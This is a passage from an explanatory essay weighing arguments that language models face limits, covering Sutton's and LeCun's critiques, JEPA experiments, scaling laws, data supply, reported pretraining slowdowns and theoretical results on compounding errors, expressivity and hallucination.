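Javed is more open to human data than Sutton's slogans suggest. He told Sequoia Capital that developers can do as much pretraining as they like, provided the model keeps learning afterwards. But he would train a new foundation model from scratch rather than try to fix an existing one, because his algorithms learn how much each weight should change while they learn everything else.

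Sutton thinks that synthetic data, which companies use to supplement human text, may be the next bitter lesson. Any program that generates data describes a much smaller world than the real one, and he sees no way to generate data about what is going on in other people's minds. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of …* notes that this objection is weakest in maths and code, where answers can be checked. The article contrasts Sutton's view with that of Karpathy, who thinks that language models are more like ghosts distilled from human writing than animals that grew up through experience, and that improving them is a legitimate path.

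### Do people learn by imitation?

Sutton would prefer to start with animals. He argues that no animal learns from examples of correct output, because its output is muscle movement and nobody can show it which muscles to move. He told Sequoia Capital that a child may hear that the capital of France is Paris but still has to work out how to pronounce it. Javed added that if he moved his mouth exactly as Sutton does, a different sound would come out.

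In reply, Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on how culture accumulates. Hunting a seal in the Arctic takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, and no one could work them all out alone. Young hunters have to copy their elders and perhaps make small improvements. Sutton agreed, but said he considered copying a small addition to prediction and trial and error, which people share with other animals.

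He also said that psychologists don't describe anything like imitation, except perhaps in extreme cases. That claim is too strong for human children. In 2005 the psychologists Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed chimpanzees and young children how to get a reward out of a box, using some steps that did nothing. When the box was transparent and these steps were visibly useless, the chimpanzees tended to skip them, but the children copied them anyway. Copying useless steps wastes effort on a simple box, but it makes sense if much of what a child has to learn is as complicated as seal hunting.

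Childhood still differs a lot from pretraining. Patel concedes that people don't learn their culture by predicting tokens, and says that supervised learning may resemble human cultural learning the way planes resemble birds. But Sutton's point about muscles doesn't apply to language models, because they produce text and can copy from trillions of words that people have written. Animals never had such examples, so the fact that they learn without them is weak evidence about whether a machine should.

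### Does gradient descent generalise?

Sutton's remaining argument applies to reward-trained models as well as pretrained ones. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, finds a solution to the problems used in training. There are often many such solutions, and Sutton argues that nothing in the procedure favours one that will work on new problems. He therefore credits any good generalisation to researchers' tinkering.

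Patel pointed out that models had gone from failing at basic sums to solving Olympiad problems. Sutton replied that nobody knows what the models had seen in training, and that if a problem has only one solution, finding it isn't generalisation. Patel then brought up programming, where many designs can meet the same specification and models had been choosing better ones. Sutton credited the people who trained the models.

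Taken literally, the claim that gradient descent has no preference among solutions is false. Suppose that a model has two weights, both starting at zero, and fits its data whenever

$$w_1 + w_2 = 2$$

The weight pairs (2, 0) and (100, −98) both fit the data. But gradient descent on the squared error changes the two weights equally at every step, so with a sensible step size it arrives at (1, 1), the smallest solution. Researchers understand this kind of built-in bias much less well in large networks, and it may not suit every problem. Sutton is therefore right that good generalisation is not guaranteed, though that is a weaker claim.

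His replies to Patel also make his view hard to disprove, because he can attribute any success by a model to training data, to the problem having only one solution, or to human tinkering. The training-data explanation has become harder to defend since 2025, because models have solved open problems whose answers nobody had written down.

Sutton and Sutskever both think language models generalise poorly. Sutskever speculated that reinforcement learning or badly chosen data might be responsible, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*. If reinforcement learning is part of the cause, replacing imitation with reward, as Sutton proposes, might not fix the problem.

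In 2025 Sutton described language as "a small veneer" on top of what people share with squirrels. He was much more generous when he spoke to Sequoia Capital in 2026, calling it a "quarter of intelligence", though he complained that the field treats language models as all of AI. He didn't say how he arrived at that figure, and it doesn't measure what language models can do, since a model that writes a working program is doing more than using language fluently.

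### LeCun's case against text

Yann LeCun also thinks that language models are a dead end, but mainly because they learn from text. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist. His new company, AMI Labs, raised a reported $1 billion in seed funding to build world models. A year later, Sina's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported that he still argued that a system trained only on text will never reach human-level intelligence.

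LeCun often supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in around 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes alone. A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each has processed roughly the same amount of data, as text that would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

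But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because one moment of vision looks much like the next, while a sentence may sum up years of someone's experience. LeCun answers that the repetition is useful, because a system can only learn by prediction if its data contain something predictable. Vision isn't necessary for intelligence, since children born blind grow up intelligent. But those children still hear, touch and move, so their example doesn't show that text would be enough.

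LeCun instead proposes a system that learns how the world works largely by watching it. Predicting every pixel of a video would waste effort on details that nobody can predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. He therefore suggests a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, which turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that can leave out such details, and predicts the embedding of what comes next. To act, the system would use its world model to search for actions that would achieve its objective.

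LeCun gives reward a small part. In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake in which learning without labels or rewards was the cake itself, learning from labelled examples was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry on top. He and Sutton differ less than this suggests, since Sutton also expects an agent to learn most of what it knows by predicting its observations, and both want systems that plan with a model they have learned. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the field has no examples of such systems, although MuZero planned with a learned model in games. Javed quickly narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the system discovered for itself.

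Giving a language model a goal wouldn't answer LeCun's complaint about its data. His claim about text alone applies less to commercial products now that companies train leading models on images and often video too. He also objects to the models' method, partly because he thinks errors compound as a model generates one token after another.

### A small model against large ones

Balestriero and LeCun (2026) directly compared LeCun's approach with next-token prediction in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, published in October. They tested how closely text models match an image model in what they represent as similar. Both researchers work at AMI Labs and hold university posts.

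The text JEPA in the study learns from pairs of texts about the same image. In its simplest form, training reduces the average of

$$\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert^2$$

where *x* and *x′* are the two texts and *f* turns each into an embedding. An additional term stops the network from cheating by giving every text the same embedding. Two captions of one photograph may share no words, so the network has to pick up on what they have in common, which is the scene. Balestriero and LeCun call such pairs "good views". Next-token prediction instead pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation, which share an author and a style as well as a subject. They suggest that the network then spends some of its capacity on the wording.

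Their main test uses 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, DINOv2, an image model trained without text, picks the ten most similar images. The text model picks the ten captions most similar to that image's caption, and the score is the average share of picks that match. Random picks would score about 0.01.

| Text model | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA | 109 million | 0.184 |
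| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 |
| Next-token prediction, trained on the JEPA's texts | 109 million | 0.111 |

The JEPA agreed with the image model on about 1.8 picks out of ten, compared with about 1.5 for the best large language model. The JEPA had trained on 116 billion tokens, while the large models had trained on 15 to 18 trillion.

The last row is the more informative comparison because that network was the same size as the JEPA and was trained on the same texts. The JEPA reached about the same score with 42 times fewer training samples, but each of its samples contained three texts, so it used 14 times fewer tokens. Balestriero and LeCun tuned the training settings only for the JEPA, which may explain part of the gap.

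The JEPA's win over the large models depends heavily on where its training texts came from. The JEPA was given no images, but an AI captioner that was given them wrote most of those texts. Each web image had its original caption and two from the captioner. In a smaller experiment without the captioner, which paired each original caption with a paraphrase, the score fell from 0.107 to 0.060. The main result also varied between training runs. The four runs averaged 0.168, but one with a different setting scored 0.121, below both large models.

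The paper also proves that an image model and a text model will learn the same embeddings, apart from a rotation, if they train separately on pairs that relate the same scenes in the same way. The proof assumes idealised conditions that none of the experiments fully meets. It also does not cover JEPAs that predict the results of actions, which are the kind LeCun needs for planning.

In *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d’un LLM …*, Cadot (2026) summarised the study as claiming that a small model given good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. The experiments support the narrower claim that pairing texts by scene is an efficient way to match an image model's measure of similarity. They didn't test reasoning or planning, and the large models in the comparison date from 2024. The small model also needs a separate decoder to write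 a sentence.

### Is there a world model inside a language model?

The 1,024-image test comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). The paper found that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances they assign between things become more alike, and proposed that both are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. This would count against Sutton, because there is no obvious reason why a network that had learned only how people talk would organise captions the way an image model organises photographs.

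The agreement is fairly crude. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far more images. Among 1,024 images, both models may match a photograph of a car to the same image simply because it shows another car. Among millions, the image model's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a car of the same make. For one pair of models, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 images to 0.008 with 15 million, while pairs of models of the same kind continued to agree. They also found that newer, stronger language models no longer agreed with vision models much better than their predecessors did. They conclude that text and image models sort the world into similar broad categories but arrange the details differently.

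*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives somewhat more support to the original idea. It shows that larger networks can inflate common measures of similarity. After correcting for this, it finds that the overall convergence mostly disappears, but models still represent the same items as close neighbours. Koepke and colleagues reply that in a set of about a thousand items, even close neighbours share only a broad category. The same criticism applies to the JEPA's lead, which comes from the same small test and another with 5,000 images.

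More direct evidence comes from looking inside networks. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new one. It had built a model of the board and was using it, although it was trained only to predict the next move.

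In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues got less reassuring results when they trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi journeys. The networks nearly always gave legal turns, but the street map implied by their answers included roads that don't exist, and their performance dropped sharply when the researchers forced detours. Both experiments used small networks trained on narrow data, so neither settles what a leading language model contains. Together they show that next-token prediction can produce a working world model, but that good predictions on familiar routes don't prove a network has one.

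## Are the returns to scaling running out?

Even if next-token prediction can capture a great deal about the world, capturing more of it may cost more than anyone will pay. Since 2020, researchers have measured how much more computing power and data further improvement takes, and their formulas show diminishing returns. People dispute how much the remaining gains are worth and whether there is enough text left to obtain them.

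### The scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, the average prediction error that pretraining reduces. Loss fell smoothly as they added weights, data or computation. The curves were power laws, which look like straight lines when both axes are logarithmic (Weng 2026, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*). A developer could therefore train a few small models, extend the line, and predict the loss of a large model before paying to train it.

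Kaplan's team advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on larger models rather than on more text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from the same year, had 175 billion weights but was trained on only about 300 billion tokens. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that weights and tokens should grow at the same rate. They then built Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per weight. It beat DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which was four times as large and had used about the same computation.

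Hoffmann's advice has held up well, and his team's disagreement with Kaplan's came from technical details. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), one team resolved the disagreement by correcting for three differences in how the two groups trained their models and counted computation. Another found that much of it arose because Kaplan's team had left some weights out of its count.

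Hoffmann's team also fitted a formula for the loss *L* of a model with *N* weights trained on *D* tokens:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

They estimated *E* at 1.69, *A* at 406.4 and *B* at 410.7. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text. It can't be zero, because nobody can be sure which word comes after "I really like". The other two terms are the loss added by having too few weights and too little text.

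For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, or 6 × 10²³. If a developer had a hundred times as much computation and used it to train a model with ten times the weights (700 billion) on ten times the tokens (14 trillion), the loss would be 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81.

A hundredfold increase in computation lowers the loss by about 0.12, which is half of the loss above *E*. Another hundredfold increase would lower it by only about 0.06.

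The exact figures are uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data from one of the original plots and found that the published formula fitted it badly. Hoffmann's team had rounded the constants too much, and their fitting software had stopped too early. With the corrected constants, the same hundredfold increase lowers the loss from about 1.97 to 1.89, and *E* rises to 1.82. This corrected floor roughly equals the loss the original formula predicted for the larger, hypothetical model, so it would be unwise to treat either value of *E* as a known limit.

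### What a small fall in loss can buy

A drop in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 looks small for a hundred times the computation because the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy. Even a weak model can guess what follows "the United States of", so a better model gains more on the hard tokens, such as the result of a calculation or, in an example Sutskever has used, the name of the murderer at the end of a detective novel.

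Small gains also multiply. In the worked example, the larger model gives the correct token a probability about 13% higher on average, which makes the actual text of a 1,000-token passage about 10⁵³ times as probable. Similarly, if a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of its jobs, while one that is right 99.9% of the time will finish 90%.

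A lower loss doesn't always help this much, because a model can also reduce its loss by learning trivia or habits of style that nobody needs. The formula predicts loss rather than ability, so it can't show how much the next reduction will improve what the model can do.

The curve also has no point at which more computation stops helping, and researchers keep finding ways to reach the same loss with less of it. For example, the startup Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026) that it had matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, with about a fiftieth of the computation. Doing so cost roughly half a million dollars.

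Better methods gave Magic a much lower error curve, but its own results still show diminishing returns. It trained four models, each with about ten times the computation of the one before, and measured their error on research papers that weren't in their training data. The error fell by 0.064, then 0.056, then 0.024.

The claim that these gradually diminishing returns will reach a hard limit needs further support, such as Coveney and Succi's theoretical argument about reliability or evidence that a resource will run out.

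### Is the text running out?

The most obvious possible limit on scaling is the supply of text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimated the world's stock of public human text and predicted that high-quality text would probably run out before 2026. Their 2024 revision put the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected that, if trends continued, developers would be training on datasets of about that size between 2026 and 2032.

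In the worked example, the first hundredfold increase in computation needs 14 trillion tokens, the second 140 trillion, and the third 1,400 trillion, which is more than even the highest estimate of the stock.

Companies use up text faster than this. Smaller models cost less to run, so companies often train them on far more tokens than Hoffmann recommends. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Jerry Han (2026) estimate that leading models are trained on up to a hundred times Hoffmann's ratio. At that extreme, a model with 100 billion weights would need 200 trillion tokens, a large part of the text Epoch thinks is available.

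Sutskever made the argument famous at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more," he said, because there is only one internet. He predicted the end of pretraining as people knew it and named agents, synthetic data and extra computation when a model is used as possible successors.

Developers have since tried to get more out of the text they have. One way is to filter it more carefully, which makes each token more useful but shrinks the supply.

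Another is to train on the same text several times. *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) summarises the research on this. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that the first few passes over web text help almost as much as new text, but later passes add little. Kim and colleagues then got more from repetition by greatly strengthening weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero and so makes it less likely to memorise the text. They also averaged the outputs of several separately trained models.

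Satheesh and colleagues applied methods like these to scientific data. Their models matched others trained on up to 56 times as much unique data for molecules, and 24 times as much for DNA and crystals. These methods use extra computation to make up for scarce data, which is worthwhile for a company that has plenty of chips but not enough text. But the models were small, and nobody has shown publicly that the methods save as much data in the largest training runs.

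Developers can also have a model write new training text, but training on it can make models worse. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the last, and found that the models gradually lost the rarer parts of the original data and then deteriorated. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models avoided this decline if the synthetic text was added to the human text instead of replacing it, which is closer to what companies do.

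In its 2025 report on the model Kimi K2, the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared two ways of reusing factual text in training. Training on the same text ten times gave 24% accuracy on factual questions. Training once on each of ten versions rewritten by a model gave 29%.

Outside maths and code, this result does little to weaken Sutton's objection that synthetic data describe too small a world. Rewriting an encyclopedia article helps a network learn the article's facts, but it can't add any that the article leaves out.

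### How much of the progress came from better data?

Filtering seems to have mattered a lot. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. The earliest recipe was GPT-2's, and the earliest collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest recipe was OLMo 2's, and the latest collection was UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and was selected from the whole web with more sophisticated filters.

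Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of these recipes and collections, then scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. They didn't compare losses, because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its own training data.

With the largest compute budget, 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and switching recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent, and adding their separate effects accounted for 88% of the variation in scores.

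The main reason for caution is that the models were small. The largest training run used about a 60,000th of Chinchilla's compute. Junk in the training data does more harm to a small network, which has little spare capacity, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Patel and Han also point out that better recipes may have helped mainly by stopping enormous training runs from breaking down, which small experiments can't measure. In their results, efficiency improved by a factor of 1.57 a year when data and recipes improved together. An earlier estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues was 3, though with a very wide margin of error.

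Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. If this holds for large models, pretraining has relied heavily on a source of improvement that will eventually run out. Most of the datasets Patel and Han used were selected from the same scrape of the web, and choosing its best pages more carefully can bring only limited gains. They didn't test synthetic data, so they couldn't tell whether it can continue those gains. They had no particular reason to think that progress was about to stall.

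### The reported slowdown

The idea that scaling had stopped working became popular in November 2024. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic, and Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that "there is no wall".

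Outsiders couldn't check either side's claims at the time, because the companies kept their models' losses secret. In November 2026, OpenAI published its models' losses on code from its private codebase, and they largely support the reports about OpenAI. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, observes that GPT-5.2 was little better by this measure than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier.

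But OpenAI's models had improved enormously in the meantime. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets some of these losses beside the models' scores on Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The losses are much lower than in the worked example because they come from different text, so only the differences between these models matter. GPT-4o and o3 are almost identical in pretraining, but o3 scores 22 points higher in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Pretraining had slowed at OpenAI, as the reporters said, but AI had continued to improve, contrary to what some readers concluded.

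OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Its loss was clearly lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored ten points higher on the index, so the larger training run had worked. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes how OpenAI used its private code to evaluate the model because public tests had leaked into training data. But OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and many customers didn't see enough difference to justify the price. OpenAI withdrew the model from its service for developers that July. GPT-4.5 is a good example of diminishing returns, because reinforcement learning produced a bigger improvement for much less money.

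OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. After more than two years of anticipation, many users found it underwhelming, and some demanded GPT-4o back. Critics, including Marcus, took it as proof that scaling had failed, but it wasn't much of a test of larger pretraining. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had used less training computation than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found it more worthwhile to focus on later stages of training. The name had led people to expect another jump in size like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

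### Sutskever's age of research

In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, published that November, Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said companies had loved scaling because it was a low-risk investment. If they bought more chips and data, they knew they would get a better model, whereas researchers might come back with nothing. As a result, he said, everyone did the same thing, and there were now "more companies than ideas".

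He thought this age was ending, partly because the data are "very clearly finite" and partly because models were already so big. He said a hundred times more scale would make a difference, but he didn't believe it would transform everything. He expected a return to research, "just with big computers".

His deeper complaint was that models generalise poorly. He compared two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and another who does very well after 100. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He said models are like the first student, only more so, because companies train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. If he is right, a company could keep raising its models' test scores without giving them the second student's judgement.

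Many people took this to mean that scaling had stopped working. The Decoder (2025) reported his clarification that current methods would keep bringing improvements and wouldn't stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. His claim could therefore be true even if models keep reaching lower loss.

His account of the history looks less accurate. He noted in the interview that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining with Gemini 3. Within a few months, OpenAI's pretraining was improving faster than at any other time covered by the company's published figures.

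### Pretraining speeds up again

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses because he wanted AI companies to agree on limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most methods for improving models only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a lot of data. Kaplan reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Pachocki wants companies to stop at agreed levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models better. He would have little reason to propose this if he thought pretraining had stopped improving models.

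*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed Pachocki's figures for METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. At the new pace, an improvement as large as that from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 would take about two months.

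Some of the acceleration could be an artefact. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the measurement may have produced the graph's shape. Mowshowitz doubts this, and most readers took the acceleration to be real.

Its cause is harder to establish. A contributor to the forum LessWrong suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research all at once, and had plenty of spare computing power to use. On this account, the flat stretch was largely due to one company's engineering trouble, and the steep stretch is partly a recovery that may not last.

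More computation and better methods could both lower the loss, and OpenAI hasn't shown how much each contributed. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures but still wanted to see them plotted against computation. Without that graph, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company moved further along its old scaling curve or found a better one.

According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and in many cases far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which finished training in 2022, at about 2 × 10²⁵. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models therefore used at most about five times the computation of a model four years older. The scaling formula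 predicts only a small improvement from that increase, so most of the progress must have come from better data, better methods and later training.

Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki by publishing the company's loss curve, which falls over time, as OpenAI's does. He calls loss an excellent research tool but warns that it leaves out reinforcement learning. According to oaoage, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the capability index. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November showed a large drop in loss and was clearly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model.

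Loss has fallen faster at OpenAI, but two widely used indexes of general ability don't yet show the sudden change one might expect if pretraining there sped up sevenfold. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises METR's tentative explanation, which is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens as they work. Two models with the same loss could then have quite different abilities.

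### How much room is left

Companies can still add computation, though probably not at the present rate for long. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) estimated that AI chips already took up about 15% of the relevant factory capacity, which leaves room for fewer than three doublings before further growth depends on new factories. It forecast that growth in training computation would slow by around 2029, because of limits on either factory capacity or investment, and that AI progress would slow perhaps two or three years later.

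The supply of text is harder to judge, because companies don't disclose how much they use or how much of it is synthetic. Epoch's range for when public human text would be fully used includes the end of 2026, but any shortage hasn't yet stopped pretraining from improving. The most valuable missing data may now be step-by-step records of people's work rather than web pages. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of these records for every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow AI progress but not stop it.

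Developers may not need much more from pretraining in any case. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) calls it plausible that later training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

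## Do theoretical results prove a ceiling?

Diminishing returns make progress expensive, whereas a proof could show that some abilities are out of reach however much a company spends. Critics of language models have offered several such proofs. The mathematics is mostly sound, but it often relies on assumptions that don't describe the systems people use.

### LeCun's compounding errors

The best-known argument fits on one slide. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, declared that models which write one token after another are "doomed". Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

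$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If *e* is 0.001, a 1,000-token answer is right 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer is almost never right. LeCun adds on his slide that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The redesign he has in mind is a system that plans with a world model.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind the formula: every token is equally likely to be wrong, errors are independent, and nothing later can repair them. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

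Models' mistakes are not independent, but this alone only slightly improves their chance of completing a long task without one. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that models made a mistake on 3.1% of reasoning steps that followed a correct step and on 8.9% of those that followed a mistake. Because mistakes cluster, the same number of them falls in slightly fewer answers. If these rates held throughout a 100-step task, a model would complete it without a mistake 4.3% of the time, compared with 3.5% if mistakes were equally common but independent.

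*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that only 5 to 10% of tokens, such as a "not" or part of a factual claim, carry real risk, while the rest follow almost automatically. If a 1,000-token answer has 90 risky tokens, each wrong 1% of the time, the whole answer is still right only 40% of the time. Longer answers do worse unless their share of risky tokens shrinks. Arbuzov and colleagues think it does, but they haven't measured it, and they call their account "a synthesis, not a derivation".

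The argument depends mostly on the assumption that errors are permanent. A wrong digit halfway through a calculation ruins the result only if the model never goes back to it. When a model can write "that can't be right" and try again, very few single tokens prevent it from reaching a correct answer.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simple model of this. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run that contains an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. With no repairs, 11% of runs are still going after 100 steps. If the agent also has, say, a 45% chance at each step of repairing the error, 76% are still going after 100 steps, but only 6% after 1,000. Repair slows the exponential decay but doesn't end it. The decay would end only if the chance of a fatal error kept falling as the job went on.

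### How well models repair their errors

Models recover from many of their mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 613 pairs of errors made by AI agents. The agents recovered from the later error without help in 57% of the pairs, and in 76% of those where both errors were the same type. But agents that fixed only some of their errors completed about as many tasks as agents that fixed none.

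Training models to reason at length helps on some problems. On a set of competition maths problems, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that such models reached the right answer in 41% of attempts that contained a detected failure, compared with 18% for ordinary models. On maths problems with pictures, the two kinds of model recovered from failures about equally often.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, makes the more cautious claim that models that check their work without outside feedback don't reliably become more accurate, and some get worse. In one comparison, a model that was right 94% of the time corrected 17% of its errors, while GPT-3.5, which was right 66% of the time, corrected 27%. The stronger model's errors may have been harder to find. Running a program or a proof checker is a much better test of an answer than rereading it.

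A model's mistakes can also cause it to make more. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models did worse when their context contained earlier errors, and that larger models were no less prone to this. Models trained to think before answering were not affected. The best of them, GPT-5, could carry out over 2,100 steps of a simple task, while the second best, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432.

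So LeCun's formula describes a model that writes without going back over its work, and even then only roughly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) cites a proof that next-token training can entirely avoid amplifying errors if the network can represent the process that produced the data. Human writing is probably too complicated to meet that condition exactly, but the proof does mean that writing one token at a time doesn't by itself cause errors to amplify.

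### What a network can compute in one pass

LeCun also objects that a language model spends the same amount of computation on every token, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible. The model passes its input through a fixed number of layers and then has to produce a token. Theorists have made this objection precise.

A transformer that answers immediately does face a real limit, because it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. *Let Me Think!* (2025) defines this class using circuits of simple gates, which output the AND, OR, NOT or majority of their inputs. The circuit can get wider as the input grows but not deeper, so it can do many steps at once but can't carry out an ever longer chain of steps in which each depends on the last.

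One example is determining whether two points in a network are connected, such as whether a series of flights links two airports. If certain standard but unproven conjectures are true, no transformer can do this in one pass for route maps of every size.

A model that writes down its working can list the airports one flight away, use that list to find those one flight further, and so on. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, shows how much this adds to what a transformer can compute. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) covers their results and the case where the model can write without limit.

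| Steps written for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most problems that need very little memory |
| About *n* | Any task that requires tracking a fixed number of states |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a computer can solve |

Theorists prove the larger results by having the transformer imitate a simple computer. The tokens it writes serve as the computer's memory, and each new token records one more step.

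These proofs use a simplified transformer and inputs that can grow without limit. A real model has a finite context, so a long enough computation would need external storage for its working. The proofs also show only that suitable weights exist, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training may not find them. Still, the limit in the first row applies to answering without any working, and a model can be allowed to write out its working on a hard problem.

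### Is hallucination unavoidable?

People usually call a confident false statement a hallucination. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), by Ziwei Xu and colleagues, uses the word for any output that differs from the correct one, and proves that every language model must hallucinate on some task. The proof has three steps:

1. List every possible language model and every possible question.
2. Invent a task in which the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on down the list.
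3. Every model now gets infinitely many questions wrong, because it fails every question from its own number onwards.

The argument applies to any list of programs that a computer could generate, including programs built to Sutton's or LeCun's designs, so it isn't specific to language models. Nobody would want the task done either, since its only purpose is to contradict the models.

*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives a more natural example. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every piece of code, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. Language models have the same limit, but they can still detect the common kinds of endless loop and report uncertainty about the rest.

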